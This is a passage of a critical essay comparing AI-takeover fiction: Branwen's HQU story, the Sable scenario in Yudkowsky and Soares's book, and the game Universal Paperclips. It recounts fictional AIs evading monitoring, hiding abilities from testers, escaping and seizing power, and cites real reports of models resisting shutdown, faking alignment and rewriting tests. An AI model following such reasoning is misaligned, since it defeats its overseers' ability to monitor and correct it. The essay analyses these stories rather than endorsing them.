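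That answer covers Dream and Vista better than Face. Face despairs when the robot's senses first overwhelm it, and says that its siblings' trust surprised and emboldened it. Neither reaction obviously follows from wanting to be known by humans. One can explain them as part of Face's campaign to be loved, but the same explanation would justify any human feeling that Harms chose to include. When a narrator has a motive to sound human, its author can write it as a human being, and readers can't tell whether the motive really accounts for what it says it feels.

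Another drawback of Face's purpose is that the narrator must spend its time on people, who may not be what interests the reader. An anonymous reviewer on A Very Literary Wiki, who read the novel in 2018 and again in 2021, enjoyed the dealings between the siblings but found many of the human characters dull. The reviewer wanted fewer conversations with them and more of the minds trying to outwit their makers.

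Branwen's outside narrator can report a calculation without explaining why the machine would tell anybody about it. HQU doesn't need to care about humans or be good at talking to them. But the narrator has a strong personality, full of puns, old internet jokes and contempt for bad software. Clippy takes on some of that personality because the narrator's jokes appear in the same sentences as Clippy's plans. Branwen doesn't explain this humanlike voice because it belongs to the narrator, whereas Harms gives the machine itself such a voice and explains why it has one.

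Branwen's readers were more troubled by the motive. One wrote that HQU's reason for becoming Clippy didn't make sense, though some other mistaken goal could replace it without changing the rest of the story. Another asked why HQU couldn't just as easily conclude from its reading that it was a friendly AI. Trying friendliness first would be safer, since HQU could still take over later if it turned out to be Clippy.

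This argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is a reason to believe in God. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, who would reward different things. The same reply applies to HQU, which has read about many possible AIs. A LessWrong user called iceman made the point as a joke in a long comment addressed to any AI that might be reading, insisting that such an AI was much more likely to be CelestAI, a character from the story *Friendship Is Optimal* who satisfies human values "through friendship and ponies".

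Another reader defended Branwen by arguing that HQU takes an interest in Clippy's story because it ends with a machine controlling its own reward, and HQU has a reward too. Stories about friendly AIs tend to involve complicated human values that look nothing like HQU's goal, so they give it no useful ideas. The defence is fair, but it makes the fiction less important to HQU's motive. On this reading, Clippy is mainly an example of a strategy that HQU might also have found in a computer-security manual.

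Others doubted that a model like HQU would pursue reward at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past, but that doesn't by itself show that the trained system wants reward and will look for new ways to get it. Branwen's plot depends on this further assumption, and researchers still disagree about when it is justified.

### What later systems have changed

Harms assumed that a new AI would be good at logic and bad at understanding people, but language models could chat, console and flatter before they were reliable at arithmetic. Any of them could now explain how far humans believe claims of altruism, which Growth does not know in the novel. Nobody builds language models by giving each module a single clear purpose, so the tidy motives in the novel seem less realistic as engineering than they did in 2016. Harms's worry about a machine that hides from its testers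 what they are looking for has held up much better.

Branwen came closer on several points. Models do learn to play characters from their training text, and they will play Clippy on request. Developers also train them to reason in an inner monologue, as HQU does, and to act as agents on websites. MoogleBook gives HQU live internet access because nothing very bad has happened so far. That seems less far-fetched now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, though Cotra's explanation of those agents' goals involves no fictional model.

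Other parts of the story have dated. HQU evolves from random code in an overnight experiment, whereas the leading language models came from expensive projects that used designs chosen by people. HQU also rewrites itself continually as it works, so a passing thought about Clippy can carry over into every later task. Most commercial models keep the same internal settings from one conversation to the next.

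Branwen's story is now itself part of the writing about Clippy that a model might learn from. One reader on LessWrong thought HQU's conversion very implausible but was still "a little nervous" that web crawlers could find the page. The reader asked whether Branwen could block the crawlers and get the Internet Archive to delete its copies.

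## The Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote their nonfiction book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, for the general public, whereas Branwen wrote for people who already followed machine learning. They argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built one with today's methods or anything like them, and that governments should agree to stop the work. Part I gives the argument and Part III the policy. Part II is a three-chapter story about a dangerous AI named Sable.

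In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that writers turn aliens and AIs into humans in funny suits. Part II was a chance to avoid this, but he and Soares also needed it to make sense to readers who knew nothing about the subject. Those aims conflict because Sable needs more explaining if it thinks less like a person.

### What happens in Part II

A company called Galvanic builds Sable. (Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten mistakenly calls the company DeepAI.) Sable has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on. One night, Galvanic's engineers run it on 200,000 specialised chips for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers.

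During the night Sable works out that it could do more with extra resources and fewer restrictions. It gets past Galvanic's monitoring unnoticed. Over the following months it spreads outside the company and gathers money, computers and human helpers, including people who believe it is their boyfriend. Then it causes a pandemic. People need AI to find treatments and make up for lost workers, so they give it far more computing power and watch it less closely. Eventually Sable makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs people to keep its machines running. Everyone dies, either because Sable kills them or because the waste heat from its factories boils the oceans.

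Galvanic has trained its models not to escape and has checked its safeguards on earlier models. On the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they made the company fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable". A novelist would give the same reason, since a main character needs obstacles.

### Thoughts that were never in words

An outside narrator tells the story and follows Sable's thinking closely, much as a novelist might follow a prisoner planning an escape. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes by the makers of a video version, quotes examples from the book. Sable "knows that Galvanic is going to do more gradient descent on it tomorrow" (gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a model during training). It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because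 a proof would bring it "more attention than it wants".

The narrator also keeps warning readers not to picture Sable as a prisoner. Sable "doesn't mostly reason in English, or any other human language", and its thinking on all those chips is "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" than like a crowd of people talking. The comparison still uses human brains, but nobody has ever been one of 200,000 that share memories. Readers can therefore learn how Sable's thinking fits together without being able to imagine being Sable, much as Nagel suggested one might describe an experience to someone who cannot have it.

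*Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes another warning from the story. Sable pursues knowledge and skills, but not "for the joy of knowledge", because it "does not work that much like a human, inside". Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful with the verb outside the story, where they write that training gives AIs drives that "might look from the outside like 'wanting'". Their narrator just writes "wants". Robinson could joke about a ship that labels its own metaphors, but qualifying every verb would stall a thriller.

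Sable reasons in internal number vectors instead of words, a method called neuralese. A chatbot that reasons in words computes a long list of numbers at each step, uses the list to choose one token (a word or piece of a word), and adds that token to the text it reads at the next step. A model that reasons in neuralese passes the list itself to the next step without choosing a token.

Each of Sable's vectors is a list of 16,384 numbers. If a chatbot chooses each token from 100,000 options, the choice carries at most 17 bits of information, so 17 yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify it. If each of Sable's numbers is stored in 16 bits, one vector takes up 262,144 bits, over 15,000 times as many. Much of that may be repetition or noise, so the ratio is only an upper limit on how much more a vector could convey than a token. But even a small fraction of those bits could carry far more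 information than a single English word.

Sable's narrator has no original sentences to translate, unlike someone translating Lem from Polish, who can also ask another Polish speaker whether the English is fair. Like "the dog knows it's time for a walk", "Sable knows that Galvanic will train it tomorrow" describes what its subject is ready to do and leaves open what goes through its head. That is often good enough for following a plot, but readers can't check it, and in a novel they would hardly think of trying.

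Sable's thinking then moves further from English. Galvanic's engineers gave it neuralese, but during the night it accumulates so many thoughts about how to think that they turn into "a language in which the content differs". Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the difference between science and folk theory. Alexander illustrates the comparison with lightning, which people once attributed to gods and now describe as an electrical discharge. A translator whose readers know only about gods can either teach them some physics or write "god" and lose the meaning.

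The narrator of Part II does neither, reporting only that the new concepts exist and what Sable concludes with them. So where Sable is most alien, readers get a description of its language but no sample of it. They still understand Sable better than its makers do. Galvanic's alarm doesn't go off, because it worked on the way earlier models thought, while the narrator explains Sable's plans to readers in clear English. Galvanic could have stopped Sable that night if anyone there had had the same explanation.

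### A trillion vectors

The narration includes enough figures to work out how much the narrator leaves out. Sable thinks a hundred vectors a second on each of 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, which is 57,600 seconds:

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 = 1,152,000,000,000

That makes about 1.15 trillion vectors, which the book rounds to "over 1 trillion". Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that each vector is worth one English word and that a person thinks 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day. That is 192,000 words a day, or about 70 million a year, so a trillion words would take a little over 14,000 years, the figure in the book. The unrounded 1.15 trillion would take about 16,400 years.

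Part II probably runs to about forty pages, or roughly 12,000 words at 300 words a page. Dividing 1.15 trillion vectors by 12,000 gives about 96 million vectors for each word of story. If the word count is off by half in either direction, the ratio is still in the tens or hundreds of millions. Part II also covers everything that happens after that night, and the night itself seems to take about ten pages. Counting only those pages would give nearly 400 million vectors a word.

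Robinson's ship had the same difficulty with its archive and solved it by following Freya. Yudkowsky and Soares follow the thoughts that lead to Sable's escape. Most of the trillion vectors must be about mathematics, because that is what Galvanic asked for, and a random sample would presumably be abandoned proofs. This selection makes Sable look more like a schemer than it would to someone who could see all its thoughts.

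Selecting so little of a mind's thinking can give a misleading picture of it. At the book's rate, a person thinks nearly three billion words in forty years. If somebody recorded an honest accountant for that long and kept one word in a million, they could probably put together several pages of an embezzler's diary. Sable does escape, so the narrator isn't accusing it falsely. But the motive that takes up most of the story might be a very small part of Sable's thinking, and readers can't tell from the story whether it is.

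### What Sable wants

On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain Sable's motives by quoting a list of tendencies that training has produced. Sable pursues knowledge and skill, probes the boundaries of every problem, and will "never waste a scarce resource". These tendencies are the seeds of "weird (i.e., not-very-human-like), unintended preferences", but Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what those preferences are. By contrast, a paperclip maximizer has the stated final goal of making paperclips, and Branwen's HQU has that of setting its reward as high as possible.

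Hardly any step in Alexander's summary of the plot would change if Sable's final goal were paperclips or prime numbers. Whatever its goal, Sable needs computing power, money and helpers, and it has to avoid being caught. It spares people early on because they still maintain the data centres. It also limits its own intelligence because it isn't sure that a more intelligent successor would share its aims. Galvanic had the same problem with Sable but was less cautious.

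Sable's instrumental goals explain why it takes control, but the ending, in which everyone dies, also requires a final goal that has no use for living people. In Part I, Yudkowsky and Soares describe another invented AI, Mink, which a company trains to keep users chatting, and go through several versions of what it might want once it is superintelligent. In the simplest, which they consider far too simple to be realistic, Mink puts humans in cages and makes them chat with delight all day. People survive in this version, though unpleasantly, because Mink wants something only they can give. In a second version, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills everyone. In a third, it prefers partners that send it strings of nonsense such as "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp".

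A post on the forum LessWrong, *Early stage goal-directednesss*, uses Sable to argue that an AI might start pursuing instrumental goals before it has a settled final goal. Suppose training has given it two imperfect habits, to obey its restrictions and to keep trying new approaches when it is stuck. On a very hard problem the usual approaches fail, and one remaining option is to get more computing power than the humans wanted it to have. At this stage the AI is still trying to solve the problem it was given. It notices only later, when it has more time to think, that its goals conflict with one another and with its makers' wishes, and it then begins to sort out what it wants.

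This fits Ajeya Cotra's account of the OpenAI agents that wanted better internet access without a specific plan for it. It also makes Sable easy to follow at the start of the story, when readers most need help, because anyone who has faced an impossible problem and thought about borrowing a cleverer friend's notes can understand how the trouble starts.

A reader argued in the comments on the post that final goals might be more predictable than this suggests, because when people's rules of thumb conflict, they tend to fall back on more dependable ones, and training would probably encourage an AI to do the same. The reply was that predicting an AI's goals is an important and difficult research problem, but that the goals would very likely be "pretty surprising and weird", since a very powerful AI would have ways of satisfying its drives that never came up in training. If the reply is right,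 Yudkowsky and Soares were wise to leave the final goal unspecified, because any goal they named would probably be wrong.

### Whether such a motive is human

Readers can follow Sable because it wants some of the things people want. Critics of AI fiction might therefore conclude that Sable is a human schemer without the fear and vanity.

However, people often follow motives without supposing that a humanlike mind lies behind them. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict that it will protect its queen by working out which moves help it win under the rules, without attributing feelings to it. Money, computers and secrecy would similarly be useful to almost any agent in Sable's position, whether it had evolved or been built. Sharks and dolphins both have fins because fins help with swimming, even though sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals.

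The Riemann hypothesis is a good test because the two ways of predicting Sable give different answers. A reader who relies on what Yudkowsky calls empathic inference will imagine having solved such a famous problem, and will expect Sable to announce the solution or at least find it painful to keep quiet. A reader who asks only what would help Sable get more resources will expect it to hand in a few lesser results and not mention the solution. Sable behaves as the second reader expects, and the passage gives no hint that it minds. It is similarly patient about killing people, whereas film villains tend to strike too early or explain their plans because they are angry or want an audience.

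The opposing case is that readers will put some human feelings back into Sable as they work out what would help it. Most will ask themselves what they would do if they wanted more computers and didn't mind lying, which is empathic inference with a few assumptions changed. "More attention than it wants" sounds sly, which is a human quality. When Sable builds narrower versions of itself, "lobotomized so as to follow orders", the narrator's verb suggests a surgeon, a victim and a certain coldness.

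However, how readers arrive at a prediction doesn't determine what the character is like. A person can predict the path of a thrown ball by imagining throwing it, though the ball is nothing like a person. The more serious objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares make Sable a single agent that keeps the same aims throughout. It thinks in 200,000 places, makes copies of itself, and expects Galvanic to retrain it, yet the narrator always describes one "Sable" that knows, decides and looks after its "future instances". People stay much the same from one day to the next because each has one body and one memory. A program that runs in thousands of copies might behave more like Harms's quarrelling siblings, or like something no English pronoun fits.

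Sable's motives aren't especially human, but Sable may well be humanlike as an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares have some reason for writing it that way, since they argue that training an AI to succeed at long tasks will make it pursue its goals consistently. They may be right, but consistent goals also make a plot much easier to write.

### A story slow enough to follow

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they made the story easier to believe than the future will be. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they say they chose it because "it's plausible and easy to write." They set the story close to the present because a later date would have required them to invent and explain more technology, not because they are confident that events will start soon.

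Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine describing the present to somebody in 1925, when most people had never driven a car or listened to the radio. Explaining social media, globalization and obesity would take so much background that the listener would get lost, and would probably find the account less believable than a made-up future with better trains. The real future should be just as full of odd details that serve no purpose in a plot. They write that the Sable story is "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because it leaves such details out.

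In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to speed. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and it might have become superintelligent almost at once. *If Anyone Builds It* could then have gone straight from its seventh chapter to its ninth. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this quite possible but thought readers wouldn't accept it, so they wrote "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". As an example of something too strange for fiction, they imagine a headline in which Sable's makers launch a pornographic anime companion and win a defence contract while their chatbot is still calling itself Adolf Hitler. They point out that this had just happened with xAI and its chatbot Grok.

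The defence is honest, and it answers the complaint that events wouldn't unfold in exactly this way. But if Yudkowsky and Soares chose each step partly because readers would find it believable, its believability is no evidence that it would happen. The same goes for Sable's character. They slowed its actions down until people could follow them, and may have done the same to its thoughts.

### Needless drama

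Alexander thinks they failed even at being believable. He had worked on *AI 2027*, a story-form forecast of several competing AIs gradually becoming more powerful, and he admired that team for writing about superintelligence without sounding like bad science fiction. He wanted something more like *The Martian* than *Star Wars*. The Sable story, with its sixteen-hour deadline, stolen cryptocurrency, infatuated helpers and man-made plague, struck him as "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". Each twist gives a sceptical reader another reason to doubt the story.

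He objects most to what Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law", the discovery that lets Sable think better on more chips. He calls it a deus ex machina. As far as he knew, nothing like it existed, and it happens to produce the sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky and Soares expect and more moderate researchers don't. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares believe in the jump, they should have spent their time defending it.

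Alexander has two explanations for the drama. One is that the authors really do imagine a single AI going from harmless to frightening too fast for anyone to react. The other is that they have been arguing since about 2005 with people who insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI power, so they make Sable gain it through hacking and disease. Alexander thinks companies will give AI power because it makes economic sense. That would make a duller story, but it would require a less extraordinary AI.

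Ball (2025) was harsher in *The end is nigh*, published in the Spectator. He called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and poor analysis, and complained that it never explains why safeguards would inevitably fail. The story does include a safeguard that fails, but Ball wanted an argument for why failure is inevitable.

Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also objected to the sudden jump, and thought the scenario depended on an explosive growth in intelligence that the book barely discusses. Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, replied in Harms (2025), *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that Sable becomes vastly superintelligent only after it has control of the planet. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had arranged this on purpose to show that their case didn't depend on an explosion. Collier accepted that she had put the point too strongly, but she still didn't think the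 story was gradual, because Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with the will and the ability to escape.

The dispute is partly about narrative technique. Like Sable, Branwen's HQU changes during one night. A single night gives a story a beginning, and it lets the author show the machine's change of mind in a scene instead of spreading it over three years of software updates. But readers of Part II can't tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares included the night because they expect such a night or because the story needed a scene.

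### Sable on video

AI in Context, which makes videos for 80,000 Hours, retold the story in about forty minutes and changed several features that critics disliked. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* credits Phoebe Brooks as the video's director and gives its title as "The AI book that's freaking out national security advisors". The makers dropped details such as Sable's long-term memory and the repeated waves of the pandemic for simplicity. They also wanted Sable to resemble a larger version of existing language models, so it reasons in word tokens and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind on many chips. They say they wanted to show that a dangerous AI wouldn't necessarily need "major architectural breakthroughs", not to criticise the book.

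This partly answers Alexander's complaint, since the parallel scaling law is gone. It also removes much of the translation problem. If Sable reasons in words, a narrator can quote it instead of paraphrasing, and readers can judge for themselves whether "wants" is a fair description. They still have some reason for caution, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer.

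If Sable thought in words, the plot would have a different problem. Its makers could read its thoughts, or have another AI read them, so the storyteller would have to explain why nobody did. The book avoids this by having Sable think in neuralese, which its makers can't read. Any writer who lets the audience read a machine character's thoughts but hides them from the other characters has to justify the difference.

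Separate copies also change the character. The book's Sable can easily be "it" because all its parts share what they learn. Copies that think separately have to tell one another things, and might disagree or fail to pass something on. "We" would suit them better, though they started out identical and so have less to quarrel about than the siblings in *Crystal Society*. Calling them all "Sable" makes them sound more united than they may be.

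### What a story like this can prove

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the most sustained attack on the book's use of fiction. The three published it on the website of their company, Mechanize, and they open by remarking that critics tell them their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. They complain that one of the book's three parts is entirely about a fictional AI and that most of the other chapters open with a parable. In the chapter arguing that AIs will have alien motives, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two invented creatures and over 1,400 words about Mink, but "effectively zero empirical research". They conclude that the ideas might make "interesting speculative fiction" but are a poor guide to reality.

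Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the arguments in Part I, rather than the story, "are what ultimately carry the case". They include the story in Part II to show how those arguments might fit together in practice, and because some people find a danger more real once they can picture it. The second purpose is persuasion, which a vivid story would serve equally well if the danger were imaginary.

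A story can answer the claim that such a thing could never happen by giving just one route in which every step is feasible. Critics can then test the steps one at a time, as Collier did in her exchange with Harms. She reported that the biologists she had talked to were extremely sceptical that an AI could do the necessary biology without many slow real-world experiments. If they are right, this particular route is not feasible. 80,000 Hours instead supports parts of the plot by listing real research beside them on its page about the video, including studies of models that resist shutdown, notice they are being tested, or pretend to share their trainers' aims. Branwen did something similar with his links. Such references make individual steps more believable but don't show that one leads to the next.

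A story is much worse at showing that something is likely. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole plot is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Every detail that makes the story more vivid lowers it further. Yudkowsky and Soares know this. They claim only that people would reach the same ending by some other route if this one failed. "They all lead to the same place," they write in Part II. But a single story can't show that, because it follows only one route. They acknowledge that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing and say they had no room for them.

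Instead they invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well, and predict that its AI will be unrealistically easy to control or unrealistically weak. The exercise is useful because it makes optimists spell out their assumptions, but it isn't much of a test when the people who issued the challenge also decide what counts as unrealistic. Collier would accept that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but she objects that the book's title presents it as certain. One story in which people lose can't establish that certainty, because it can't rule out others in which they don't.

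Barnett and his co-authors also argue that the existing evidence counts against alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares list real cases of AIs behaving badly on their website, such as a model that blackmailed people in a test, one that cheated on coding tasks, and Grok's praise of Hitler, and say that this is what one would expect from alien drives. Barnett and his colleagues reply that all of it is "distinctly human". Collier similarly argues that today's models learned from human writing and that their motives when they misbehave "haven't exactly been alien".

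If they are right, Sable's inhuman mind is the unrealistic part, and a more accurate story would give the machine recognisably human vices. Such a machine could still be a threat, since plenty of humans would be dangerous with Sable's powers. But it is also unclear whether human-like behaviour in an AI reveals a motive. One disputed case is Sydney, a chatbot persona that declared its love for a journalist and raged when he wouldn't leave his wife. Harms asks whether Collier really thinks Sydney was jealous, and doubts that it was an agent at all. A model that has read many jealous letters can write another without being jealous, so its words are weak evidence of any motive, human or alien.

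Barnett and colleagues' main criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is that the theory predicts nothing about present systems, so nobody could ever refute it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts. The objection is fair, since people do reason successfully about things that haven't happened yet, but the reasoning has to rule something out. The criticism fits one half of Sable's motives better than the other. Nobody can check a final goal that the book leaves unspecified. But if hard tasks push a capable AI to look for ways around its restrictions, weaker AIs ought to do this too, at least sometimes and clumsily. In the discussion with Collier, a defender of the book cited models that had done so by rewriting the tests they were supposed to pass. Researchers can therefore look for this motive in real machines, and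 it is also the one that readers can follow most easily.

Collier replied that the authors were being inconsistent. If Sable is only a stronger version of models that already cheat, then what people learn from catching those models should help them contain Sable. In the story it doesn't, because Sable starts thinking in concepts that the old safeguards can't detect. Collier called this "a parable, not an argument", and she is right that the story doesn't show that this would happen. Researchers could partly test it, though, by building an alarm that detects forbidden plans in one model's thoughts and then trying it, unchanged, on a more capable model.

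## Universal Paperclips and other games that make the player the AI

*Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game that Frank Lantz released on 9 October 2017, puts the player in the role of an AI that makes paperclips. Players pursue the AI's goal themselves, instead of having a narrator explain it as in the Sable story. The page opens with a count of zero paperclips and a button marked "Make Paperclip". Players who keep going turn the universe into paperclips over the next several hours.

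Lantz directed the Game Center at New York University. GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* adds that he had earlier led game design at Gamelab, the studio behind *Diner Dash*. *Universal Paperclips* is a clicker game, in which the player collects some quantity and spends it on ways to collect more, faster. Wordshore's MetaFilter post *The unclicked life is not worth living* (2019) quotes Lantz telling the New Yorker that clickers attracted him partly because people consider them "gutter culture", and that they are addictive "like slot machines". He started his own to learn the programming language JavaScript. He thought it would take a weekend, but it took nine months. He chose the paperclip maximizer as the theme and had the player make its decisions.

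### Selling clips

Each press of the button turns an inch of wire into a paperclip. The player sells the clips, buys more wire and sets the price. The essay *2017*, from the series 50 Years of Text Games, reproduces an early screen on which the player has made 37 clips, has 29 unsold, and is charging 25 cents each, with "Public Demand" at 32 per cent. A Gamezebo review, quoted in The Loop's *Universal Paperclips Review* (2018), gives the basic rule that a lower price means higher demand. The screen shows no formula, so the player adjusts the price by watching the unsold stock, which keeps growing if the clips are too expensive.

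A player writing for Critical Video Game Studies kept demand at around 100 per cent because anything higher seemed absurd. Then the player noticed that extreme demand brought in more money per second, and stopped worrying about what anyone would do with so many clips. Playing well meant giving up common sense about what people want. A Vice reviewer wonders what a world with 30,000 per cent demand would look like, and whether its people wear paperclip jewellery and live in paperclip houses, but the game never shows this.

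The player soon buys AutoClippers, machines that make clips without clicking, and then MegaClippers, which are 500 times as powerful. A player who runs out of both wire and money can choose "Beg for More Wire". The button's description reads "Admit failure, ask for budget increase", an early hint that the player works for somebody.

### Buying trust

After 2,000 clips, a new panel appears with the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification". The AI's human supervisors appear only as a number called Trust. For each point of Trust, the player can add a processor or a unit of memory. Processors produce operations, which the player uses for research, and each unit of memory can hold 1,000 of them. When the memory is full, the processors start producing a second resource, creativity. The player earns a third, yomi, by running tournaments between simple strategies. The word is Japanese for "reading",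 and players of competitive games use it to mean guessing what an opponent will do.

The supervisors grant Trust when the total number of clips reaches certain milestones, which include 89,000, 144,000, 233,000 and 377,000, according to the players' guide on the Universal Paperclips Wiki. Each milestone is the sum of the two before it, so the total must grow by about 60 per cent to reach the next one. If the pattern continues, earning 20 more points of Trust after the 144,000 milestone would take a total of about 2.2 billion clips.

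The AI can earn Trust much faster by doing people favours. The wiki lists four large ones:

| Project | Operations | Yomi | Trust gained | Operations per point of Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male Pattern Baldness | 20,000 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Cure for Cancer | 25,000 | 0 | 10 | 2,500 |
| World Peace | 30,000 | 15,000 | 12 | 2,500 |
| Global Warming | 50,000 | 4,500 | 15 | about 3,330 |

A player with 20 units of memory, all full, and no unspent Trust can cure baldness at once. Curing cancer takes 25 units of memory, so the player would first need five more points of Trust (ignoring the extra operations that quantum computing can supply). Curing baldness earns 20 points of Trust, enough to add the memory needed to cure cancer and have 15 points left over, so it is the better first choice by every measure on the screen.

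Lantz is making fun of the supervisors, who give the AI twice as much trust for curing baldness as for curing cancer. But the player decides to leave the cancer patients waiting, usually without feeling callous, because the panel lists only each project's requirements and rewards. The choice also distinguishes two motives that would otherwise look alike, since an AI that wanted to help people would start with cancer, while one that wanted more computing power would start with baldness. The player behaves like the second AI without having to be told how it thinks.

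All four favours become available after the player completes a project called "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which gives one point of Trust. The project takes its title from Yudkowsky's name for an old proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Researchers once discussed the proposal as a possible answer to the whole problem of controlling an AI.

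The AI can get its last few points of Trust by giving its supervisors money. The first gift costs $500,000 and the price doubles each time, so ten gifts come to $511.5 million. With 100 points, the player can release the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "Autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". A message then reads "All of the resources of Earth are now available for clip production". The panels for money, demand and human trust disappear, because the AI no longer needs them.

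### The Earth and everything else

In the second stage, the player turns the planet into paperclips. Harvester drones collect matter, wire drones make it into wire, factories turn the wire into clips, and solar farms supply the power. A screenshot from this stage in 50 Years of Text Games shows 5.9 octillion grams of matter still available, close to the mass of the real Earth. Building any of these machines uses up paperclips, so the AI has to give up some of what it wants to get more of it. Early factories took 100 million clips each, but by the time of that screenshot the next one takes 22 quadrillion.

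The wiki warns that this is perhaps the easiest stage to get wrong. Building too many drones for the power supply slows everything down. Leaving Earth takes 5 octillion clips and a large store of energy, and by then there may be no wire left, so the wiki advises recycling most of the solar farms. The AI in the game plans only as well as its player, and Vice's reviewer points out that a few bad purchases can leave a player waiting for days, far from the explosive growth that people who worry about superintelligence expect.

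In the third stage the player sends out probes that copy themselves. The player gives the probes Trust, as the supervisors once gave it to the AI, and divides it between abilities such as speed, exploration, self-copying and resistance to hazards. Some of the copies stop caring about paperclips. The game calls this "value drift", and the drifters soon start a war. On one screen, the player has launched 2,385 probes, which have had 77.6 octillion descendants. About 5.9 octillion of those, or one in thirteen, have drifted. The player has explored less than 0.007 per cent of the universe.

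Because the growth is exponential, that percentage barely moves for hours and then shoots up. When no matter is left, the player has about 30 septendecillion (3 × 10⁵⁵) paperclips, according to PCGamesInsider.biz.

### What the screen leaves out

*Universal Paperclips* has hardly any text about what the AI thinks or feels. Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, compares it with *Lemonade Stand*, an old computer game about running a small business. *Lemonade Stand* opens with "Hi!", the name of the town and a description of the player's job. *Universal Paperclips* opens with only a line of welcome after a ">", like the command prompt on old computers, and players have to discover who they are.

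Schmalzer argues that the numbers represent the world as the AI sees it. The screen shows only things that affect paperclip production, so people appear as demand and Trust and then vanish. For the same reason, players never find out exactly what the HypnoDrones do to people. In effect, Lantz follows Nagel's suggestion with a row of panels, which show the player what the AI can detect and, by what they leave out, what it ignores.

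A few of the projects hint that the AI has a mind. "Theory of Mind" is named after the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others are thinking, but its only effect is to make the strategy tournaments use more resources and produce more. Early on, the AI can also write a limerick, and its supervisors reward it with a point of Trust. After the supervisors have gone, the player can use a million units of creativity on "Limerick (cont.)", which includes the words "If is follows ought, it'll do what they thought".

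The line is a joke about the philosophical problem of getting values from facts. If facts settled what one ought to do, a sufficiently clever machine would work out the right values and do what its makers had hoped. The wiki lists no reward for finishing the poem, and nobody is left to read it. It probably amuses Lantz, and players probably finish it out of curiosity, though one could read it as the only thing the AI does for its own amusement.

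The war with the drifters prompts actions that look more like expressions of feeling. The player can name the battles, build a "Monument to the Driftwar Fallen" for 50 nonillion clips, and commission a "Threnody for the Heroes", a lament for the dead that introduces the game's only piece of music. The memorial earns honour, which raises the limit on how much Trust the AI can place in its probes, so the mourning may be purely instrumental, as it sometimes is when governments put up monuments. Players can understand the purchase whether or not they suppose that the AI is sad.

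### Where the wanting comes from

The AI in the story presumably makes paperclips because someone told it to, though Lantz never shows the instruction. In practice, the game depends on the player wanting to see a number go up.

In Y Combinator's *Frank Lantz* (2018), a podcast interview, Lantz said that clicker games suited the thought experiment because their players are already in the maximizer's position. They are intelligent people who become "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal", with no reason to want the number to rise except that making it rise is fun. He wanted players to become completely absorbed, then step back and ask what else in their lives was like that. He compared this with looking at a painting, which absorbs people but also makes them notice how they see.

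Reviewers reported getting hooked on the game. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI*, the reviewer planned to take a quick look and became "a slave to the rhythmic economy" of the game. A Vice writer described a similar experience as a list of terrible mistakes, starting with taking a phone to bed. About two million people had played by the time of Lantz's podcast interview, according to 50 Years of Text Games.

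Pacific Standard's *Clicker Games, Capitalism, and the End of Work* calls such games "only mechanistically compelling". It argues that they exploit the brain's reward system through what designers call a compulsion loop, without the skill or enjoyable fantasy that other games offer, and that "almost nobody dreams of making a boatload of paperclips". This is a reasonable complaint about how people spend their time, but the dullness of paperclips helps the game portray a maximizer. If Lantz had chosen gold or victory in war, players would already have had their own reasons to want it, whereas the game itself has to make them want paperclips.

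Schmalzer thinks the player and the AI become hard to tell apart at this point, because both follow the same rule, to make paperclips. He draws on Natasha Dow Schüll's research on slot-machine gamblers, who describe a trance they call the "machine zone". Worries and even awareness of the body fade, and the machine seems to play by itself. Clicker games produce a similar state because the numbers rise faster and faster whether or not the player does anything.

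The comparison with gamblers also shows how players differ from a maximizer. A person in the machine zone may want mainly to stay in that state of mind, and will lose money to do so. A maximizer wants more clips to exist and would be indifferent to its own state of mind unless it affected production. Players of *Universal Paperclips* also want to see what comes next, and Lantz keeps them interested with stock trading, quantum computers and a space war. If he had offered only the first button and some AutoClippers, most people would have left within minutes, but a maximizer would have stayed because the count would still have gone up.

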